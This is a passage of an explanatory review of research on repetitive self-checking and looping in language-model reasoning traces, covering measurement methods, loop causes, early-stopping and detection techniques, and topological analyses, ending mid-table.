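Information gain measures how much a step adds, but not whether a step that adds little repeats earlier steps or is irrelevant. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, separate these cases with a method that splits the information two sources give about a target into four parts. These are the redundant information available from either source, the unique information in the first, the unique information in the second, and the synergistic information available only from both together.

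Suppose the target is the result of three fair coin tosses. Source X gives the first toss, the second toss and a coded version of the third, which shows the opposite face if a fourth toss came up heads. Source Y gives the second and fourth tosses. The first toss is 1 bit of unique information from X, and the second is 1 bit of redundant information. The third is 1 bit of synergistic information, because decoding it takes both sources. Y has no unique information about the target, so the total is 3 bits.

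Standard information theory can measure how much information X gives about the target, how much Y gives, and how much they give together. Three measurements cannot determine four unknown parts, so the method needs one more definition. Halder and colleagues use an established definition of the unique information in X. It is the smallest amount that X adds to what Y gives, across all joint distributions that preserve how X relates to the target and how Y relates to it. The other parts follow by subtraction.

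For a trace, the target is the final answer, one source is the current step and the other is everything before it. The repetition index of a step is

redundant − η × max(unique to the step, synergistic),

where η is a setting of at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive. An irrelevant step has no redundant information about the answer, so its index cannot be positive.

A single trace provides no probabilities, so Halder and colleagues have another model write up to 50 versions of the problem and trace with different numbers but the same steps. They compute embeddings for the steps and answers, sort them into ten clusters and count how often the clusters occur together. For the problem in the table, which asks how many hours a man runs each week, they made 1,000 versions. The index uses their setting of η = 1.25.

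| Step | Redundant | Unique to step | Synergistic | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Step 4 states the answer and the next two steps repeat it, so the index classifies all three correctly. But the result for step 5 is sensitive to the number of clusters. With 20 clusters instead of ten, its redundant part is 0.70 and its unique part is 0.57, which gives an index of −0.01. Results from the usual sample of 50 versions must be even less reliable, because ten clusters for each of the three quantities produce 1,000 possible combinations.

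On a benchmark with human-checked labels for redundant steps... the index classified 61.9% of steps correctly.

The benchmark, PRMBench, has about 750 problems with redundant steps. A method based on embedding similarity scored 51.6% and one based on information gain scored 48.4%, both close to chance. The index does better but is still wrong in nearly four cases out of ten.

Halder and colleagues also score whole traces by counting the steps with a positive index. After they averaged traces of similar length together, this count correlated with length at 0.73 to 0.95 on GSM8K. A count of repetitive steps almost inevitably rises with the number of steps, so the share of repetitive steps would be a fairer test. The index also treats a check that found no error as repetition, even if the check would have caught a mistake in another attempt, because the versions copy the structure of the trace.

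### How often self-checks change an answer

Reasoning models often check their work with phrases such as "let me verify". Kang and colleagues studied what models write after they first reach a possible answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five math benchmarks and used a language model to find every candidate answer. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 candidates. The researchers call the text between consecutive candidates a reflection.

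Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that the next candidate answer was the same as the last or both were correct. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in checks of intermediate results. The researchers had GPT-5 label the steps of traces from four models and distinguished rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from rethinking, which changes the approach. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the result. That share may depend on the problems and the labeling. In a separate set of 10,000 rechecks that the researchers built from older competition problems, about 30% were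 useful.

Text that doesn't improve a trace's own answer can still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models on each set, using the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They suggest that reflections expose a model to more ways of solving a problem. Including more examples of successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

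### What early stopping costs

If most checks change nothing, software could save tokens by stopping sooner. But it has to decide when to stop without knowing the correct answer, which is used to define k*. The table compares several stopping rules.

| Rule | Model | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when two steps in a row end with the same number | DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | −40.0 |
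| Stop at the first candidate answer | Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | −3.8 |
| Stop at the first or third candidate, depending on the question | Qwen3-8B | 24.5% | −2.9 |
| Suppress every recheck | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | −1.4 |
| Suppress only rechecks that seem unnecessary | Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | +0.5 |

The first rule, from *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, stops the model when it repeats a number. This lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number just before the final calculation, so the rule stopped it too early.

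The next two rules are from Kang and colleagues. A small model detects candidate answers, and in the third rule another small model predicts from the question whether reflection is likely to help. The loss averaged 2.9 points, ranging from 1.4 on MATH-500 to 5.0 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Stricter settings limited the average loss to 1 point but saved only 12% of the tokens.

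Long and colleagues let the model continue but interrupt its rechecks. When a detector identifies the start of a recheck, the software inserts a sentence saying the result needs no further checking. The selective version first looks up the 30 most similar cases in the collection of past rechecks and intervenes only if more than 80% of them were unnecessary. Across three models, suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Selective suppression achieved at least 70% of the savings from suppressing every recheck, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. These small average changes are uncertain, since QwQ gained 4.2 points on one year's AIME and lost 2.9 on the next year's.

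### Checks as insurance

Defenders of self-checking can reply that a rarely needed check is like a smoke alarm, which is worth having even if it never goes off. On this view, self-checking should be judged by how much harm each prevented error would have caused, not by the share of checks that change nothing.

In Kang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, continuing past the first candidate answer took an extra 4,524 tokens per problem and produced 3.8 more correct answers per 100 problems, or roughly one for every 119,000 extra tokens. When the model stopped at the first candidate, it used about 13,100 tokens per correct answer. Each additional correct answer therefore took about nine times as many tokens, but the error rate fell by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. That improvement could justify the extra tokens for a medical calculation but not for a homework hint.

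The insurance argument justifies some checks better than others. Long and colleagues' results suggest that a model can skip most rechecks with little loss if it keeps the ones most likely to find an error. A check that repeats the original calculation will often repeat its mistake. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks two models made after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

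The models could correct many of the remaining errors when prompted. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. Every case began with a wrong answer, so the result does not show how often the same prompt would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so figures from older models may understate the value of checks in current ones.

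## Why written reasoning falls into loops

Language models have long tended to repeat themselves. Holtzman and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), which showed that always favoring the most likely tokens made the models of the time write bland, repetitive text. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws tokens at random but leaves out the least likely ones. Other researchers trained models to avoid tokens they had already written. In 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues found that models repeated themselves more when their training text was more repetitive. As models grew and their training data improved, loops became less severe.

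Loops came back with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is partly because the traces used for training contain so much backtracking and restating. On competition problems at temperature zero, two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 looped in 43% and 45% of responses, while Phi-4 itself, which answers without a long trace, barely looped. Phi-4's responses are also shorter, which leaves less room for loops, although the researchers halved the number of repeats required to count as a loop.

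### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature 0 and the rates under a stricter rule of 60 repeats.

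| Model | Looping (20 repeats) | Looping (60 repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models learned from traces written by their teacher, QwQ, but the smaller one looped in 30% of responses and QwQ in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop as often as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning causes most of the difference. At temperature zero, the 20 responses to a problem should be nearly identical, so each rate reflects about 60 separate cases, and the gap between 10% and 4% amounts to only three or four problems.

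The stricter rule leaves the models in each family ranked in the same order by looping rate, but it lowers the rate far more for the largest R1-Distill-Qwen model than for the smallest. The rule misses long cycles and loops that start late, because a 500-token cycle repeated 60 times would fill the whole 30,000-token limit. The largest model's loops may have been longer or started later, as well as being rarer.

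Most models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. The researchers ranked the problems in each exam by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five easiest with the five hardest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of the easy problems and 51% of the hard ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. They often looped after finding the answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely, so problems they could solve gave them more opportunities to loop.

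### When the useful step is hard to learn

One trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B shows how a loop can begin. In the problem, the letters A to L are divided at random into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted 10,395 possible pairings. A useful next step would have been to recognize that the last word is the one whose first letter comes latest in the alphabet, which leaves two cases to count, G as the first letter of that word and G as the second. Instead, the model kept explaining that each word is a sorted pair. At first it worked this out afresh each time, but later it repeated a single statement and never stopped.

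Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ a smaller model's text up to the final loop. QwQ made substantial progress from there, even with greedy decoding, so the text had not made a loop inevitable. The smaller model gave too little probability to the steps that would have led out of the loop.

An artificial task reproduces this pattern. A map has a start point connected to a junction, and five branches lead from the junction to different endpoints. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and must write out a walk that reaches the goal. In the training walks, each move goes toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

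The model easily learns to return to the start, which is given in the prompt, but choosing a branch is hard because it must follow the branches to their ends before taking the first step. A model that cannot tell the five branches apart does best by dividing the correct branch's 0.7 probability equally among them, 0.14 each. Returning to the start keeps its 0.3 probability and becomes the most likely move, although the training walks took the correct branch more than twice as often. Greedy decoding then moves back and forth between the start and the junction forever.

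If going back has probability p and there are n other indistinguishable options, each of those options has probability (1 − p)/n. Going back is the most likely choice whenever this is less than p. With p = 0.3, three options are enough.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though the explanation does not require the model to weigh risks. They trained a model with about 85 million parameters on such walks, and its behavior largely matched the calculation. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches from four steps to two, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared.

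The match with real traces is looser because a mathematical argument has no fixed list of next moves, and many different sentences can express the same move. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the probability of every possible move in the letter problem.

### The same mistake after every restart

Another trace by the same model kept taking new reasoning steps but still returned to the same mistake. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake five more times.

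To study this kind of loop, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that no move was hard to learn. At the junction, the walk picks one of the five branches with equal probability and follows it to the end, then returns to the start and tries again if the endpoint is wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's errors were small, on the order of 0.05, but it tended to make the same ones at each visit. Its top choice was the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction.

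Greedy decoding turns such a slight preference into a fixed choice. The model visited its most frequent branch 11.8 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so this consistency suggests that the model wasn't simply copying the choices in its own earlier text.

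A small change to the training walks removed the loops. Each branch the walk had already tried became 0.1 less likely, and the untried branches split that 0.1 equally. After one failed attempt, the tried branch had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.225 each. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always found the goal.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why restarting can fail. It describes a solver that identifies one faulty step after each failed attempt and becomes less likely to repeat it. If the solver identifies faulty steps only in the second half of its solutions, its chance of choosing a correct first step can stay the same through 2^(n/2) failed attempts for an n-step solution, or 1,024 attempts for 20 steps. The digit problem shows a similar weakness, since the model found the contradiction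 at the end but not the wrong sum that produced it.

### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

The usual remedy for loops is to raise the temperature. Suppose a model has learned a probability of 0.30 for going back from the junction and 0.14 for each of the five branches. At temperature zero it always goes back. At 0.5, which squares and rescales the probabilities, it goes back 48% of the time, and at 1 it goes back 30% of the time. At temperature 1 the model escapes the loop easily, but it still chooses the correct branch only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training walks.

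The result is a run that no longer loops but takes too long. Pipis and colleagues measured this in a model trained on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, so that it could learn to try another branch. At temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 moves, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in 72% of cases within a limit that let the perfect learner succeed almost every time.

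Raising the temperature worked much better when the learning errors were small. In the experiment with equally likely branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 29.6 moves, compared with 29.9 for the perfect learner. The real models looked more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping, but their responses remained longer than QwQ's.

Another remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, even when repeating it is justified. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried a strong penalty of 1.30 on a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family. In 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the model ran to the length limit while its code got steadily worse. It replaced the correct command "writeln!" with an invented "writable!", apparently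 because the penalty had made the correct one unlikely. A penalty of 1.15 did not cause this problem in their tests.

Altering a small number of internal components in each of four Gemma 4 models reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new runs. Editing a single neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 runs the researchers had used to select that edit, but reduced loops only from six to four in 96 new runs.

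Removing a loop also does not guarantee an answer. In a test on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, additional training eliminated every detected loop from its responses to 400 prompts, but 113 of the 181 responses that had originally looped still ran to the token limit.

### Number loops and statement loops

Loops are not limited to competition problems. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems, with 100 for each of seven tasks that seemed especially likely to cause loops. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which improves an estimate step by step. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, route planning, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what a group of logicians know. The model is instructed to write out every step.

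The researchers distinguish two kinds of loop. In a number loop, a string of digits repeats until the repeated part is more than 500 tokens long. In a statement loop, one or more sentences recur more than a set number of times. The table shows results for some of the models. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the closed ones at their default settings.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
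|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
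| Qwen-Plus, thinking | 14.0% | 1.1% |

Number loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which are the same size and come from the same model family, had almost equal rates of number loops, but their rates of statement loops were 37% and zero, respectively. The closed models had few statement loops, and turning on their thinking mode did not consistently raise or lower their total loop rate.

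Temperature also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61% to 4%, but number loops only from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops rose from 20% to 39%.

Some of the published example problems make these rates harder to interpret. One requires 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a number loop. Duan and colleagues set a limit of 500 digits to avoid this, but the example exceeds it.

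Two other examples have no solution. The first asks for a route between opposite corners of a grid that avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum is 0 at the start and 36 at the goal, and each move changes it by 1, so every route must pass through a point where the sum is 3. In the second, perfectly rational logicians spend 35 rounds saying they do not know their own numbers. But each can see the other three numbers in the same row and knows that the row adds up to 50, so each could find their own number by subtraction.

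A model that loops on an impossible problem has still failed, since it could have pointed out the contradiction, but this is weaker evidence of how often it would loop on a problem with an answer. At the same temperature, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on two of 30 problems (7%) on the 2025 AIME, compared with 62% on LoopBench.

### Meaning repeats before wording

Duan and colleagues also found that when a model's wording starts to repeat, next-token entropy drops abruptly toward zero. The model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, also become nearly identical from one repetition to the next, with their cosine similarity approaching 1 in the later repetitions.

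A statement loop repeats in meaning before it repeats in wording. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the tokens in each sentence and used these averages to sort a trace's sentences into 200 groups. In the examples they plotted, the groups began to cycle (A B C A B C) well before the exact wording did, so a detector that looks for verbatim repetition would miss the early stage of the loop. Sentences in the repeating groups often expressed doubt or announced another attempt, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

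The researchers then compared 50 looping traces with 50 others. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were most frequent just before the repetition began, and the model also gave them an unusually large share of its attention. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration of attention triggers statement loops. However, a model that cannot solve a problem would probably write "Wait" more often anyway, so the comparison does not show that these words cause the loop.

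One proposed explanation for why loops persist involves a different feature of attention. The models studied attended mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. Once the recent text consists of copies, the model predicts the next token largely from those copies, which makes another copy more likely. Number loops can start in the same way without any confusion about the problem, because a decimal expansion such as 0.0000 is already repetitive.

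The same attention pattern is present in normal writing, so it cannot explain loops by itself. An experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests that training data also matters. In their branching task, the model's probability of going back to the start stayed roughly constant however long a loop lasted. After they added looping walks to the training data, at a rate of one in 1,000, the probability rose toward 1 as the loop continued. The addition barely changed the model's behavior early in a walk, but from it the model learned that walks that have already looped tend to keep looping.

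### Predicting a loop before it starts

If meaning starts to repeat before wording does, software might be able to intervene in time. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that distinguished hidden states inside a loop from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. They then used it to score each sentence as the model wrote. A high score means the sentence resembles those in a loop.

A single high score is weak evidence, so they add up the scores with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

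S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r).

Here x_i is the score of sentence i and r is the average score in normal runs. The total rises when scores are above r and falls when they are below r, but never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Suppose that r is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 and the alarm requires three sentences in a row.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
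|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The high score at sentence 2 does not trigger the alarm. The steady run of high scores that follows does, at sentence 7.

In tests on eight models, the method gave a warning before 64% to 76% of statement loops. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences before the wording began to repeat. The method gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

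An alarm at any point before the loop counted as a success, so some successes may have been false alarms in runs that happened to loop later. About half the runs in the test sets looped, whereas loops are far rarer in most ordinary tasks. For Phi-4-reasoning, the method caught 74% of looping runs and wrongly flagged 28% of normal ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 runs looped, it would catch 37 loops and interrupt 266 normal runs, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

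The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Duan and colleagues insert the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer." If the model was not going to loop, this could cut off reasoning it still needed. With early warning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of looping cases, compared with 80% when the software waited for a sentence to repeat three times. They did not report how many of the resulting answers were correct.

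Recognizing a loop already under way is easier. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), classifiers that read the hidden states of three Qwen3.5 models identified repetitive traces with 87% to 91.5% accuracy. GPT-5.4 had labeled the traces by whether they looped without making progress, so the labels could include loops that didn't repeat the exact wording. But the researchers excluded traces over 8,192 tokens, where stopping a loop would save the most.

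### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and size. Part of the conflict arises because Pipis and colleagues compared models within families, where training is similar. Across families, differences in training can outweigh size. On LoopBench, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped in 15% of cases, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has four times as many parameters, looped in 50%.

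Duan and colleagues' figures for the R1-Distill-Qwen family show the same trend that Pipis and colleagues found. As model size increased from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, the total loop rate fell from 62% to 56% to 50%, and it also fell at the other two temperatures. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10% to 4% between the smallest and largest models, but number loops rose from 19% to 26%. Larger models may be more likely to keep writing digits when told to show every step, but the researchers did not test this.

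The settings also affected the rates. Pipis and colleagues used temperature zero and found loops in 49% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on two years of the AIME. Duan and colleagues used temperature 0.1 and found loops in 17% of the same model's responses on the 2025 exam. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37% and 10%. Duan and colleagues also used a repetition penalty of 1.1 with the open models, which probably prevented some loops, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The studies also defined loops differently, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

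The choice of detector alone can greatly change how many responses are flagged. Lazaridis and colleagues applied two detectors to the same 400 responses from Qwen3.5-4B. One flagged 181 (45%) and the other flagged 74 (19%).

Size had no clear effect on looping in the Gemma 4 models from 2026. Lazaridis and colleagues asked them for long lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of a television series, at a temperature of 0.7. In 96 new runs per model, before any edits, the two smaller models looped 6% and 19% of the time, and the two larger ones 9% and 14%. Four of the six prompts were reworded versions of requests that the researchers already knew could cause loops, so these rates do not show how often the models loop in ordinary use.

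Many of these loops seem to start when a model lacks the facts it needs. In one run, the smallest Gemma model listed 47 mostly correct constellations and then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41 places. The largest model (31 billion parameters) sometimes used thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of one television episode. It rejected each attempt, wrote that it was looping and started over in slightly different words. When the researchers edited the two larger models to suppress exact repetition and allowed longer outputs, most of the remaining failures were reworded loops like this, which the loop detector often missed.

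## When returning to earlier ideas helps and when it signals failure

A model that keeps going back over the same ground can look as if it is reasoning badly. Loops that run to the length limit fit this view, since they end without an answer. But many traces return to earlier ideas and still finish, and the argument that repetition shows degraded reasoning needs four premises to cover them:

- A trace that returns to an earlier idea has stopped making progress.
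- Traces that return more often end in wrong answers more often.
- Poor reasoning explains that link, not the difficulty of the problem.
- Text that adds no information cannot help a model reach the answer.

The two invented runs show that a run can return to earlier ideas and still make progress. Both go back to A six times and to B six times. After the first return, the looping run adds no new ideas, while the revisiting run adds five of its eight. A count of returns is therefore of little use without a record of what came next.

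### Cycles in reasoning graphs

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) counted returns in real traces. They split each trace into steps at line breaks, then used averaged hidden states to sort all the steps from a benchmark into 200 clusters. Duan and colleagues later clustered sentences in a similar way. Each cluster is a node in a graph, and arrows connect the nodes in the order the model visited them. A cycle is a return to a node after a visit to a different one, and a trace's cycle count is the largest number of returns to any single node.

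Traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, averaged about five cycles, significantly more than traces from its base model. Cycles were also more common on harder benchmarks. Among reasoning models of different sizes, the largest had the highest cycle count and the highest accuracy on the 2024 AIME. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if returning to earlier ideas were a sign of bad reasoning.

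The study did not control for length, however. Reasoning models write longer traces, which have more chances to return to one of the 200 nodes. The clusters also group steps by type more than by idea. One cluster contains additions, such as a total of 88 chairs and a total of 84 sofas. A trace that adds up the chairs, multiplies two other numbers and then adds up the sofas completes a cycle without repeating anything. Some cycles were also unhelpful. The 14-billion-parameter model had at least one cycle in every AIME trace but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model, and Minegishi and colleagues found that the smaller model switched between languages and repeated itself.

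Both invented runs have a cycle count of 6, so this measure does not distinguish them. The graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes, ranks them in the wrong order. Minegishi and colleagues interpret a large diameter as broad exploration, but the looping run has the larger diameter. If all links have the same length, its diameter is 7, because it went through its eight ideas in a single line. The revisiting run kept passing through A and B, so every idea is within three moves of every other and the diameter is only 3.

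### Loops across several attempts

A loop can also appear across many attempts taken together. In *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem several times and merged steps with the same meaning. They then treated each remaining step as a point. The distance between two points depends mostly on how similar the steps are in meaning, and partly on where they occur in the reasoning and how confident the model was in them.

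To find loops among the points, they used persistent homology, which connects all points within a threshold distance of each other and gradually raises the threshold. If four steps sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides connect at a threshold of 1 and form a loop around an empty middle. At about 1.41, the diagonals connect too and the middle fills in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the two thresholds, about 0.41.

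Across eight benchmarks, correct answers tended to come with more persistent loops. Persistence alone gave an AUC of 0.74, meaning that a randomly chosen correct case had higher persistence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.78 on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loops as lines of reasoning that confirm one another.

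The merging removes repetition first, so this is not evidence that repetition helps. A sentence that a model wrote 50 times would contribute one point. The analysis also pooled different problems, so easy problems might have produced both the persistent loops and the correct answers.

### Holes in the use of words

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, propose the seemingly opposite idea that better reasoning has fewer or shorter-lived holes. They treat words as points, leaving out very common ones, and process a text one sentence at a time. They connect two words in the same sentence with a line, three with a filled triangle, and larger groups with the higher-dimensional equivalent. A hole forms when words that occur together in pairs link into a ring that has not been filled in.

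Their example is a short proof about the remainder when an odd square is divided by 4.

| Sentence | Claim | Key words together | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the square of an odd number | odd, square | Line |
| 2 | Squares leave remainder 0 or 1 | square, remainder | Line |
| 3 | Odd numbers leave remainder 1 or 3 | odd, remainder | Hole opens |
| 4 | So the odd square leaves remainder 1 | odd, square, remainder | Hole fills |

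The hole lasts for one sentence. Kapulkin and Kershaw add up the durations of all the holes in a text and divide the total by the average total for 200 versions with the words shuffled. A score below 1 means the text is simpler than the average shuffled version. The last sentence of the proof fills the hole by returning to three earlier concepts, so a text can revisit earlier ideas a great deal and still score low.

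Kapulkin and Kershaw compared 24 texts from each of four genres. The median score was 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for argumentative philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories. They also paired 135 mathematics papers written by an OpenAI model with human-written papers from top journals in the same fields. The human paper had the lower score in 126 pairs, or 93%, and the median was 0.58 for the human papers and 0.72 for the model's. They suggest that the human papers present a more refined version of the reasoning, but acknowledge that writing style could also explain the gap.

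For the third comparison, the researchers collected traces from 48 open models on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME and compared each model's median score with its rating on a general index of AI capability. The rank correlation was −0.444, so more capable models tended to have simpler traces, with many exceptions. They used only the first 100 sentences of each trace and discarded shorter traces. This controls for length but leaves out loops that start later and problems that a model solved quickly.

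The score is also a poor detector of loops. A repeated sentence cannot open or fill a hole, because its words have already occurred together. One sentence repeated a hundred times would have no holes, the simplest possible result. Suppose each pair of neighboring steps in the invented runs is a sentence with two words. The looping run then has one hole, which lasts 12 sentences, while the revisiting run has six holes with a total duration of 62. Shuffling gives both the same baseline, so the revisiting run's score is about five times as high. Real sentences combine more than two concepts and would fill some of those holes, but the example shows that a run with a simpler score need not be making more progress.

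The three studies measured different objects:

| Study | Points | Loop or hole | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues | Clusters of similar steps | A return to a cluster within one trace | More cycles in reasoning models than in base models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Merged steps from several attempts | A ring of related steps around a gap | More persistent loops with correct answers |
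| Kapulkin and Kershaw | Words | A ring of word pairs not yet filled in | Simpler traces from more capable models |

All three findings could be true of the same model. It might often return to earlier results, combine them in one sentence when it does, and reach the same conclusion in several ways across separate attempts.

### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when DeepSeek-R1 returns to earlier ideas in its reasoning trace. The model typically restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer in a series of cycles. In some cycles, which the researchers call reblooms, it breaks the problem down in a new way. In others, it goes back over something it has already examined, which they call rumination.

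In one of their examples, a model has to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. The model first treated the three as a block and got the correct answer, 120 × 6 = 720. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him, and got 240. This second method counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Adding the 240 seatings for Pierre at each end would have confirmed the first answer, but the model did not find these missing cases at that point. It derived 240 again in its thirteenth cycle and got a third answer, 480, in its twentieth. Going back was reasonable because the first two answers conflicted, but the returns shown did not find the source of the conflict.

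Marjanović and colleagues found that on math problems, the share of repeated five-word sequences rose with difficulty and the variety of words fell. They also found some evidence that incorrect traces repeat themselves more than correct ones. But incorrect traces were much longer on average, which by itself would raise their share of repeated sequences.

*LongReasonArena* (2025) counted a narrower behavior, in which a model moves between wrong answers, returns to a result it had rejected and repeats similar checks. Failed traces had 1.03 of these oscillations on average, compared with 0.2 for successful ones. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since a trace that finds the right answer early has fewer chances to move between wrong ones. The benchmark still helpfully distinguishes oscillation from useful self-correction, in which the model identifies a specific mistake and then moves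 on to a corrected solution.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Hard problems lead to more returning to earlier ideas and also to more errors. This alone can produce a strong correlation between returning and errors, even if returning helps. The table shows invented results for 200 traces, 100 on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one.

| | Few returns | Many returns |
|---|---|---|
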